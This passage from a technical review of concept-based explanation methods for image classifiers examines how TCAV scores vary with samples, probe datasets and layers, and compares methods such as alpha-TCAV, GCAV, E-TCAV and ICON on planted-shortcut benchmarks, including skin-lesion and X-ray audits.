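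This is a good argument about building useful models, but it doesn't make the explanation accurate. Parisini and colleagues found that, among models that represent concepts by vectors, those with more leakage can respond better to corrections, so a good response to corrections doesn't show that the concept values match their names. If a model needs information that its concepts lack, a separate term labelled "other", like the leftover part in MCD, would at least show the reader how much of the prediction the named concepts don't explain.

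## Statistical evidence: how scores change with samples, example images and layers

If an analyst repeats a TCAV test with the same network and the same photos of stripes but new random images, the CAV changes and the score often does too. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* gives the example of a concept that scores 0.7 in one run, which suggests a positive influence, and 0.5 in the next, which suggests none. Scores also depend on which photos represent the concept, which represent its absence and which layer the analyst chooses. An analyst can measure how much a score changes with these choices without knowing what the network really uses. This can reveal that a score is unreliable, but it can't show that a stable score is correct.

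### More images steady the CAV, but not always the score

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of a CAV, meaning the sum of the variances of its entries, falls in proportion to 1/*N* as the number *N* of random images grows. Doubling the number of random images therefore halves the variance. The proof keeps the set of concept examples fixed, because random photos are much easier to get than labelled photos of a concept such as stripes. It covers logistic regression, support vector machines and the difference of means. Experiments with 10 to 300 random images showed the same decline in networks for pictures, text and tables. The variance of a concept sensitivity falls at the same rate, because the gradient doesn't depend on the random images.

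The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in most of the experiments or levelled off after an initial fall, because the score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is well above zero, a slightly different CAV doesn't change the sign. But if the true sensitivity is zero, one CAV might give +0.0001 and the next −0.0001, so the image is counted with the first CAV but not the second. More random images might shrink these values to ±0.00001, but the sign would still be random.

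The variation from these borderline images doesn't average out, because the signs of their directional derivatives all depend on the same CAV. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra images are borderline. If their signs varied independently, the TCAV score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If they all flip together, the score changes by 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.1.

A sensitivity of exactly zero is probably rare, and any other value will eventually settle on one sign as example images are added. That can take far more images than anyone has. Sensitivity can be compared with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of an image's sensitivity over repeated draws of the example images. A true sensitivity of 0.01 standard errors would need 40,000 times as many example images to reach two standard errors.

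### Averaging votes or smoothing them

Schnoor and colleagues calculate how this noise affects a single image's vote. They assume that the computed sensitivity is normally distributed around the true one. In one of their cases, the true sensitivity is 0.4 standard errors above zero, so the correct vote is 1. A CAV trained on all the available images gives a positive sensitivity with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.655, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The variance of the vote is 0.655 × 0.345 = 0.226, close to the maximum of 0.25.

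The usual remedy is to train several CAVs on separate batches and average their scores. With five batches, each CAV is trained on a fifth of the images and therefore has √5 times the noise. The true sensitivity is then 0.4 ÷ √5 = 0.179 standard errors above zero, and each vote is 1 with probability Φ(0.179) = 0.571. The average of five such votes has a variance of 0.571 × 0.429 ÷ 5 = 0.049. This average varies much less than the single vote, but its mean is further from the correct answer.

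The alternative that Schnoor and colleagues propose, α-TCAV, trains one CAV on all the images and replaces the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one:

vote = Φ(κ × *S* ÷ τ)

Here *S* is the image's sensitivity, τ is its standard error and κ sets how sharp the vote is. If κ is very large, the vote is practically 0 or 1, as in ordinary TCAV. If κ is close to 0, every vote is close to 0.5. Their formulas give the following results for the same image:

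| Vote | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one CAV | 0.655 | 0.226 |
| Ordinary, average over five batches | 0.571 | 0.049 |
| Smooth, κ = 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.031 |
| Smooth, κ = 1 | 0.611 | 0.078 |

For *s* batches, setting κ to 1 ÷ √(*s* − 1) makes the smooth vote match the mean of the batch average. With five batches, κ is 0.5. The smooth vote's variance is about a third lower here than the batch average's. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under their model, the smooth vote with this κ equals the expected batch average given the CAV from all the images, so it removes the randomness of which image landed in which batch.

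The two papers therefore give opposite advice on how to divide a fixed number of images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends several runs with a modest number of random images each, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. This is sensible for someone who wants a repeatable score and keeps the ordinary vote, but it does not account for the shift toward 0.5 caused by training each CAV on fewer images. If the standard errors can be estimated well, one CAV with a smooth vote is the better choice.

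### What the posterior probability means

With κ = 1, the smooth vote is the posterior probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the computed sensitivity. A computed sensitivity two standard errors above zero gives a vote of 0.977, and one 0.4 standard errors above zero gives 0.655. The score for a class is the average vote over its images, so it estimates the share of those images with a positive true sensitivity.

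Each image needs its own standard error because noise in the CAV has a larger effect along some gradients than others. The squared standard error is *z*ᵀΣ*z*, where *z* is the image's gradient and Σ is the covariance matrix of the CAV. When the CAV is a difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the concept activations divided by the number of concept images, plus the same quantity for the contrast images.

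The probability is based on a normal distribution and a flat prior. The normal distribution is reasonable when a CAV comes from many images, but less certain with a few dozen. The flat prior treats every true sensitivity, however large, as equally plausible before the test. An analyst who expects true sensitivities to be about as large as the noise could instead use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of one standard error. A computed sensitivity of two standard errors would then give a probability of 0.92 rather than 0.98.

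Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on the CUB bird photos, using ten attributes, ten species and 40, 160 or 400 example images. For each setting, they drew the examples 250 times and compared the votes with the signs given by a CAV computed from a larger set of images. The smooth vote matched to the batch average had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV the highest. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how much confidence a score indicates.

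The larger CAV was computed in two ways. The first version was the difference between all photos with an attribute and all photos without it. Because some species have the attribute more often than others, this direction may partly reflect species. The second version compared photos with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the results. The posterior setting did best against the first version, but the more cautious setting was generally better against the second. For some of the smooth scores, the error against the second version rose slightly as the number of examples grew, because the CAV became less noisy but was still converging on a direction that partly reflected species.

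A probability of 0.98 thus refers to the sign of a derivative along the direction this CAV estimates. That direction may not represent the concept, and the effect may be tiny. With enough images, even a very small positive sensitivity produces a probability close to 1.

### Changing the probe dataset

More images of the same kind can't correct a poor choice of images. The corn-field example in the first section comes from a larger comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They explained one classifier, trained on 365 kinds of scenes, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. All three kinds of explanation they tried differed between the two datasets.

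The simplest kind of concept explanation predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels of the images. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road with the Pascal dataset. Another method, NetDissect, names single neurons after the concepts that activate them. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names with the two datasets. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

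For TCAV, separate CAVs were trained on ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined. The CAVs worked well on their own data: given one image with the concept and one without, they ranked the image with the concept higher 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. (The paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087.) For "rock" the similarity was −0.024.

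This may overstate how differently the network represents rocks in the two datasets. A classifier's weights adjust to cancel noise, as in the earlier lighting example, so two datasets with different noise can produce very different weights even if rocks shift the activation in the same direction. The difference still matters for TCAV scores, because they are computed with those weights. The similarities also don't show how often a score would change from positive to negative.

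Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but note that few large datasets have concept labels. This advice makes TCAV somewhat less appealing, since a handful of pictures from a search engine may look nothing like the training data. The researchers tested each method on only one classifier, so the size of the effect on other classifiers is uncertain.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

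A network that recognises bedrooms by their beds must be able to recognise beds, which might be expected to be easier than recognising bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easier to recognise than classes by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet18. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted it as if all concepts and classes were equally rare.

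The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird photos, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. Some concepts that explanations had singled out were also harder to learn than the class being explained. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in one method's explanation of it were toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). All ten scene classes examined had at least one such concept among the top five.

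They conclude that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. The rule seems too strict, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. The comparison also favours the classes, since the scene classifier's training was aimed at them, whereas the concept classifiers had to make do with features learned for another task. (Features from a scene classifier made no significant difference, though.)

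The result is still a good reason to distrust a high score for a concept like "screen door". If a linear classifier can barely detect screen doors from the activation, its weights probably reflect other things that appear in the same photos, and the score may measure the influence of those things instead.

### The images that stand for absence

A CAV points away from its contrast images as much as toward the concept images. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show how much this can matter for a network that recognises melanoma. They trained CAVs for 12 features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, using 70 images per feature.

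With random images as the contrast, the linear classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the CAVs seemed to change in meaning. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so the similarity between their CAVs should be negative. It was 0.11, while the CAV for regular structures had a zero or negative similarity with every other concept.

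Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts shared their contrast images. If both classifiers learned to separate lesions with visible vessels from lesions without them, both CAVs would partly represent the presence of vessels, whether regular or not. Higher accuracy had not made the CAVs better representations of their concepts, and the researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

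Before trusting any score, an analyst can compare the CAVs of concepts whose relation is known and check whether those of opposite concepts point away from each other. The same comparison can reveal concepts that are correlated in the network's training data, since such correlations can produce false positives.

### Where the concept appears in the image

In a convolutional network, most layers keep a grid of positions, and a CAV has separate weights for each position. Nicolson and colleagues computed the length of the weight vector at each position to see which parts of the grid a CAV relies on. When the concept could appear anywhere in the example images, the lengths were even across the grid, on average over many CAVs. When the concept appeared only on the left, the weights on the right were close to zero. The gradient on the right hardly affects the TCAV score in that case, so a CAV labelled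 "stripes" represents stripes on the left.

Deliberately choosing example images that show a concept in one position can be useful. In one experiment, a network was trained on computer-generated images with a class called "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, but CAVs for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. Together, the scores correctly showed that the network's response to stripes depended on their position.

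A CAV's dependence on position is a problem when it is unintended. In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders in the photo had its largest weights along the top edge. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the example images to remove any preference for one side. The classifiers became more accurate, so the original examples had probably favored one side. But the weights stayed almost as uneven as before, which suggests that the network itself represents borders differently at the top and the bottom.

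### Layers that disagree

The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. In another network trained on the computer-generated images, Nicolson and colleagues tested whether crosses influenced the class "solid red squares". The TCAV scores indicated a positive influence in the third layer and a negative one in the fourth, although the CAVs were over 93% accurate in every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the CAVs were over 96% accurate in every layer, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity.

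Nicolson and colleagues also asked whether CAVs from two layers could ever be exactly equivalent, meaning that a step along the earlier CAV changes the later layer by the same vector for every image. They prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a part that repeats with every step along the earlier CAV. Real networks rarely meet this condition. For example, if the network only replaces negative numbers with zero between two layers, a step from −2 to −1 in the earlier layer changes the later one by 0, but a step from 1 to 2 changes it by 1, so no single later vector matches both.

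The proof doesn't imply that TCAV scores must disagree, because two vectors can differ and still raise the same logit. To see how often the scores do disagree, Nicolson and colleagues took the share of layers in which a concept scored above the average random CAV, and defined

consistency = |2 × (share − 0.5)|

With four layers, the consistency is 1 if all four are on the same side, 0.5 if three are and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for the computer-generated images and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. If a coin flip decided each layer's side, the average would be 0.375, so the layers agreed much more than they would by chance. Still, the consistency was 0.5 or less for 23% of the combinations of class and concept in the computer-generated images and 14% of those in the ImageNet selection.

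Two layers can disagree without either being wrong. An early layer might represent stripes as parallel edges and a later one as a pattern on fur, and the class may respond differently to each. Nicolson and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and recommend testing several layers. But this doesn't help an analyst who needs one answer. In the melanoma network, the CAVs for a ruler in the photo indicated a positive influence on "melanoma" in one layer and a negative influence in another. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no reason to trust one layer over the other.

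### Making the layers agree

One fix, used in *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), is to merge the CAVs from all layers. *GCAV* first trains a small network for each layer to compress that layer's CAVs to a common length. A second network brings the compressed CAVs of the same concept closer together, and a third combines them into one vector. The method then expands this vector back into a CAV for each layer and computes TCAV scores as usual.

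The TCAV scores vary much less between layers afterwards because the third network is trained to minimise that variance. Its training objective also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original CAVs, with one third of the variance's weight. The lower variance therefore shows that the training worked, but the average scores are needed to judge whether the explanations improved.

| Network and class | Concept | Mean score, before → after | Standard deviation across layers, before → after |
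|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet, zebra | striped | 0.783 → 0.699 | 0.185 → 0.042 |
| GoogleNet, zebra | dotted | 0.463 → 0.373 | 0.218 → 0.019 |
| MobileNetV2, zebra | striped | 0.601 → 0.600 | 0.145 → 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2, zebra | zigzagged | 0.618 → 0.628 | 0.095 → 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2, honeycomb | honeycombed | 0.572 → 0.511 | 0.106 → 0.018 |
| MobileNetV2, honeycomb | stratified | 0.474 → 0.508 | 0.066 → 0.017 |

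The GoogleNet result is plausible because stripes still score well above dots. For MobileNetV2, zigzags score higher than stripes for "zebra" both before and after merging, with more agreement between the layers afterwards. The result is worse in the last two rows, where a honeycomb pattern scored 0.098 higher than a stratified one for the class "honeycomb" before merging, but only 0.003 higher afterwards. If the network does rely on the honeycomb pattern, merging removed most of the evidence for it. Deliberately altered inputs can also shift concept scores, and He and colleagues found that their merged scores still shifted, but less.

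In E-TCAV, Aslam and colleagues compute scores only at the penultimate layer and use them to approximate the scores at the few layers before it. This saves time because the sensitivity at the penultimate layer is the same for every image. To test the approximation, they define the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores.

The difference of means gave an agreement mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers. For comparison, a layer in which every concept scored a neutral 0.5 would still have an agreement of 0.5 with the penultimate layer, because a single CAV there scores either 0 or 1.

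There were also large exceptions. In a ResNet50 tested for stripes in several ImageNet animal classes, agreement fell from 1.000 in the nearest layer to 0.244 in the fifth, which is so low that most of the scores must have pointed in opposite directions. In a DenseNet tested on celebrity faces, agreement was 0.200 in the nearest layer but 0.999 in the one before it. Each layer of a DenseNet adds only a few channels to those already computed, which may explain why neighbouring layers can differ so much.

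Some of the instability comes from the classifier that produces the CAV. For an Inception network tested on skin lesions, the average standard deviation between runs was 0.251 with support vector machines and 0.123 with the difference of means. Aslam and colleagues explain that a support vector machine depends on the few images closest to its boundary, which change with every random batch, while a mean uses every image.

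### Whether agreement is evidence

Agreement between layers supports a score only if errors in one layer's score could occur without the others. GCAV's training pulls the layers' scores together, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. E-TCAV doesn't force the scores to match, so agreement there shows that a score isn't an accident of one layer. But neighbouring layers compute similar things, and all the CAVs come from the same example images. If every striped photo shows a savannah, the CAV in each layer can mix stripes with savannah, and the scores will agree because they share that mistake. Agreement between CAVs from images collected in different ways would be stronger evidence, since those CAVs are less likely to share a mistake.

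The melanoma network shows that agreement between scores can be weak evidence that the CAVs represent the intended concepts. The ruler's CAVs came from accurate classifiers, but their scores contradicted each other. For many of the medical features, the scores agreed across layers with either set of contrast images, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Yet with random contrast images, the classifiers behind those scores were right at most 65% of the time. Irregular features are more common in melanomas, so their CAVs may have pointed toward malignant lesions in general, which would also produce a high score for melanoma in every layer.

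## Experiments in which the concepts a model uses are known

A concept score can be the same in every run and every layer and still be wrong. Nobody knows which concepts an ordinary network uses, so the score can't be checked against them. Some researchers therefore add a cue to the training photos, such as a written word, train a network on them and check whether it has learned to use the cue. Then they compute the concept score and see whether it agrees with what they found.

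### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in this way when they introduced it. They took photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption on each, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. In the 0% version, every photo of a cab carries the word "cab". In the 30% version, each photo has a 30% chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead. A network could learn to classify the photos using the image, the caption or both.

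To find out which, they measured each network's accuracy on photos without captions, which should stay high only if the network relies on the picture. They then trained picture CAVs on each class's photos, and caption CAVs on captioned images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

For cabs, accuracy without captions suggested that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all four. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose with the share of wrong captions. The cucumber result is better evidence for TCAV because the networks differed in how much they relied on the picture, whereas a method that always gave pictures a high score would have produced the same result for cabs.

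Results from two classes and four networks can show that TCAV is sometimes right, but not how often. Kim and colleagues also didn't report a measure of how closely the scores matched the ground truth. That ground truth is approximate, because accuracy without captions shows whether a network can classify from the picture alone, not how much it relies on a caption when one is present. A network could classify uncaptioned photos perfectly and still classify by the caption whenever the two disagree. Something similar happened in the Visual-TCAV experiment with coloured tags, where wrong tags caused errors in networks whose TCAV scores for the objects had hardly changed.

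### Dogs in the bamboo forest

Yang and Kim (2019) ran a larger test in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They cut 10 kinds of objects out of photos and pasted them into 10 kinds of scenes, making 1,000 images for every pairing, or 100,000 in all. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Objects therefore matter far more to the object network, so a good score for them should be much higher in that network. Yang and Kim compared TCAV with six heatmap methods, and TCAV showed the largest difference between the two networks.

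They also trained ten scene networks on data in which dogs appeared in one scene class, two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests is a useful clue to the scene, but a dog that appears everywhere is no clue at all. Removing the dogs from the bamboo forest images showed how much each network depended on them:

| Scene classes with dogs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
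|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without the dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

TCAV scores for "dog" correlated with the drop in accuracy better than any heatmap did. But the drop was 14 to 21 percentage points for the first six networks and about zero for the other four, so a method could correlate well with it just by distinguishing the networks that use the dog from those that don't.

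The choice of example images also made the test easier for TCAV. The dog CAV came from 100 scenes with a pasted dog and 100 scenes without one, so the two sets differed in little besides the dog. Sets of photos from a search engine rarely differ in so little besides the concept. Yang and Kim do not guarantee that methods that pass will work on real images. They argue only that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

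*Hide and Seek* reports a less favourable result for TCAV from networks without a planted cue. It measured a concept's true importance to a class as the average fall in the class's predicted probability, over 100 images, when the concept was blacked out. Across pairs of class and concept, the rank correlation between this drop and the TCAV scores was 0.19 to 0.32 for three networks trained on celebrity faces and 0.03 to 0.12 for three trained on everyday scenes. The paper's own method did better, but it also works by hiding concepts, which the paper acknowledges could inflate its correlations. That similarity doesn't explain TCAV's low correlations. One reason for them may be that TCAV counts signs, so it can detect that a network uses a concept without measuring how much.

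### A shortcut that nobody suspects

In the tests with planted cues, the researchers knew which cue to look for and trained a CAV for it. Someone auditing a real model usually doesn't know which shortcuts it might have learned. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the model is meant to use, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three shortcuts in the training data: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each marked a single class. The networks were trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted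 a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and class. This check is more direct than accuracy without captions because it measures the shortcut's effect when it is present.

For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect. Adebayo and colleagues first ran TCAV with the planted shortcut added to this list. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It also gave few false positives on clean networks, whereas heatmaps often highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it.

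When they left the shortcut off the list of concepts, the scores for the six body parts did not differ significantly between the shortcut networks and the clean ones. An analyst would have seen a sensible list of bones and joints for a network that relied on the hospital tag. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same, and with few concepts the test may have had little power. But TCAV scores each concept separately, so there is no obvious reason why a score for the wrist should reveal a tag.

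A method that discovers concepts, such as ACE, might find the tag without a user specifying it, but ACE can do this only if its segmentation step isolates the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues tried that step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers with a shortcut, the median was 4 among people who saw only predictions. Among those who saw TCAV scores, it was 2 if the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts and 3 if not. Of the explanations tested, only TCAV scores led people to reject the classifier, and only when they had been warned.

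In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain more information than people notice. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without on simple drawings of shapes, then trained a classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On explanations from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 71% to 74% of the time for a concept method and 72% to 89% for heatmaps and lists of influential training images.

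For the concept method, though, most of this came from images that contained the planted cue, where accuracy was 79% to 86%. On images without it, accuracy was 58% to 65%. The classifier had also been trained on dozens of networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect. An analyst who doesn't suspect the shortcut can't have such networks, so the result shows that the information exists but doesn't show that anyone could use it in an audit.

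Cardozo and colleagues make a stronger argument against the measures used in the earlier study. One measure, which compares an explanation with the ideal one, scored a perfect heatmap at 1.000 and pure noise at 0.965. The measures also have different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't show whether TCAV outperforms heatmaps. Neither objection affects the basic result that TCAV detected the tag only when someone tested for it.

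### How correlated concepts create false positives

Adding more concepts to the list makes it likelier that the shortcut is on it, but also that some concepts correlate with the class or with each other. A small example shows what happens then. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier has a layer with a single number, which is 1 for every melanoma and 0 for every benign lesion. The network ignores the dark ring that a microscope lens leaves around some photos. The probe dataset looks like this:

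| | With ring | Without ring |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (activation 1) | 90 | 10 |
| Benign (activation 0) | 10 | 90 |

The best a linear probe for the ring can do is predict "ring" when the activation is 1, which is correct for 180 of the 200 images. This 90% accuracy comes entirely from how someone collected the photos, so it is not evidence that the network has learned about rings. If half of the images in each group had rings, the same probe on the same network would be right 50% of the time.

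The ring's apparent effect on the activation disappears when each diagnosis is considered separately. The activation is always 1 for melanomas and 0 for benign lesions, whether or not a ring is present.

### ICON: dividing up a layer's variance

ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), the method of Rane and colleagues, extends this comparison to many concepts and many-dimensional layers. A layer's activations vary from image to image, and ICON calculates what share of that variance each concept explains, given the other concepts and the true class label. It needs a few hundred images with labels for every concept. For one layer, it works as follows:

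1. Put the concept labels and the class label in one table and the activations in another, with a row per image. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find a weighted sum of the label columns and a weighted sum of the activation columns that have the largest possible covariance. Each set of weights has length 1. This technique is partial least squares.
3. Subtract from each table what its own weighted sum accounts for, and repeat step 2 on what remains. Stop when a new pair of sums explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
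4. For each pair, calculate how much of the layer's variance the labels explain through it.
5. Divide that amount among the individual labels. Take them in order of their squared weights from step 2, add them to a regression one at a time, and credit each with the extra variance it explains.
6. Add up each label's credit over all pairs. Whatever is left is the unexplained share.

The amount in step 4 is

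share of pair *i* = ‖γᵢ‖² × Var(*h*ᵢ) × *R*ᵢ² ÷ Var(*H*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the weighted sum of activations, γᵢ lists how strongly each activation column varies with *h*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ² is the share of the variance of *h*ᵢ that the labels explain, and Var(*H*) is the total variance of the layer. If one pair's activation sum accounts for 50% of the layer's variance and the labels explain 60% of that sum's variance, the pair's share is 0.30. The weighted sums from different pairs are uncorrelated, so their shares don't overlap. The labels' shares and the unexplained share therefore add up to 1 in every layer.

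In the ring example, the activation has a correlation of 1 with melanoma and 0.8 with the ring. Melanoma gets the larger weight and enters the regression first. It explains all of the activation's variance, so its importance is 1 and the ring's is 0. If the ring had entered first, it would have received 0.8², or 0.64, and melanoma the remaining 0.36.

### A simulation with 100 candidate concepts

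To test ICON against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated small images of coloured shapes and a yes-or-no outcome for networks to predict. They also generated 100 concepts, of which only 15 affect the images. Two of these 15 also affect the outcome, so they act as shortcuts, while the other 13 change only how the image looks. Of the remaining 85, three affect only the outcome, 22 are unrelated to anything, and 60 have no effect but have a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15. A network given only the images can't use any of these 85, so their true importance is zero.

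For the 15, the true importance is the share of a layer's variance that comes from changing the concept while everything else varies as usual. The researchers trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. To measure error, they scaled the true and estimated importances so that each set added up to 1, then halved the sum of the absolute differences. If the true values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and a method gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2, because the method assigns a fifth of the importance to the wrong concept.

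| Layer | ICON's error | Error of the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal *R*²) |
| Penultimate | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial *R*²) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial *R*²) |

Marginal *R*² is the variance a concept explains by itself, and partial *R*² is the explained variance lost when it is dropped from a regression on all the concepts. Marginal *R*² has the same weakness as the linear probe in the ring example. As a useless concept's correlation with a real one rose from 0 to 0.6, the useless concept's score grew by a factor of 8 to 16 with marginal *R*² and 8 to 12 with linear probes. With ICON, it grew by at most a fifth.

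Partial *R*² doesn't have this problem, but it gave useless concepts several times as much importance as ICON did, even when they correlated with nothing. This is probably because, with only 500 images, any extra concept explains a little of the variance in hundreds or thousands of activation columns by chance. With about 5,000 images, partial *R*² matched ICON at the penultimate layer. ICON's error had already levelled off at about 250 images, which matters in medicine, where few images have labels for many concepts. At the logit, where there is only one column to explain, ordinary regression works slightly better.

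The comparison with linear probes and CAVs is less fair. The simulation defines true importance as a share of variance, which ICON estimates but TCAV scores and probe accuracy were never meant to measure. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of those methods partly reflect this difference in scale. The growth in false positives doesn't depend on the scale, because a concept with no importance should score zero on any scale that measures importance.

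### Planted artifacts in skin images

The same researchers also used real photos of skin lesions. They inserted the dark ring of a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanomas, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a network on each version. To see how much each network relied on the ring, they tested it on images with rings at the same rate as in its training data, and on images without rings. The difference in accuracy grew from 0.2 percentage points for the 10% network to 7.0 for the 90% network.

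They scored nine artifacts and nine diagnoses for all ten networks on the same images. At the logits, ICON's score for the ring rose from about 0% to 43% of the total importance it assigned to the 18 labels. The score therefore increases with the strength of the shortcut, at least when ring and melanoma are only weakly correlated in the probe dataset (0.30 here).

Their test for false positives is the one from the first section, in which a linear probe gave the ring up to 12% of the importance in a clean network trained on images without rings. ICON's score for the ring stayed under 1% in the last two layers, however strongly ring and melanoma were correlated in the probe dataset. The CAV-based scores fluctuated but stayed high throughout.

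Correlation between two artifacts had a similar effect. The researchers took the network trained with rings on 40% of the melanomas and added timestamps, which no network had seen, to some of the images with rings. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation between timestamp and ring. The score from ordinary CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11% across probe datasets, and the score from the difference of means stayed near 9%. Averaging doesn't help here, because the timestamp tends to appear with the ring, which the network uses.

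A network that never saw a ring in training can still react to one, for example because the dark border resembles the edge of a dark lesion. Rane and colleagues treat the ring's true importance as zero because the network can't have learned to rely on it. Adding a ring to individual photos and comparing the logits before and after would test that assumption directly.

### When a network uses two correlated concepts

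In the tests of false positives, the correct score for the extra correlated concept was always zero, which favors a rule that gives shared variance to the strongest concept. The simulation has the same bias because its 15 real concepts were independent of each other apart from their links with the outcome, and every concept made to correlate with one of them was useless.

Suppose instead that a network uses both the diagnosis and the ring, and that its activation is 0.51 × melanoma + 0.49 × ring, with both labels rescaled as in step 1. In the probe dataset from the table, ICON attributes 90% of the variance to melanoma and 10% to the ring. If the weights are changed to 0.49 and 0.51, it attributes 10% to melanoma and 90% to the ring. This small change in the network reverses the audit's result. When the weights are this close, a different sample of images could also reverse it.

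Sharing the credit equally doesn't always work. Shapley values, which average over both orders, would give the two concepts about 50% each here, which seems right. But for the network that ignores the ring, they would still give the ring (0.64 + 0) ÷ 2, or 32%. The regression weights distinguish the two networks, since they are 1 and 0 for the network that ignores the ring and nearly equal for the other. However, they become unstable when concepts are strongly correlated and there are few images.

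Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine which concept should be credited with the shared part, and that they chose the rule to reduce false positives in a first screening. As a result, a real shortcut can get a low score if it correlates with something the network uses slightly more. A probe dataset in which rings are equally common in melanomas and benign lesions avoids this problem, if one can be collected.

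### Variance in a layer is not an effect on the output

ICON measures how much of a layer's variation is associated with a concept, whether or not the rest of the network uses that variation. In the simulation, the 13 concepts that only change how the image looks account for 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the logit, 32% to 46% at the penultimate layer and 1% to 2% at the logit. Even an error-free ICON score would therefore rank concepts that barely affect the prediction as important in an earlier layer. Rescaling adds to this problem because it gives an activation column that hardly affects the logit as much weight as one that strongly affects it.

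For this reason, Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers. In the skin networks, the ring is present in the early layers of both the clean network and the one trained with 40% rings, because it is visible in the photos. It fades from the later layers of the clean network but remains up to the logits in the network trained with rings. Even in later layers, the score describes what varies together in the probe dataset, so they advise confirming any suspected concept with a separate test, as they did in their audits of brain scans.

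### What the unexplained share can reveal

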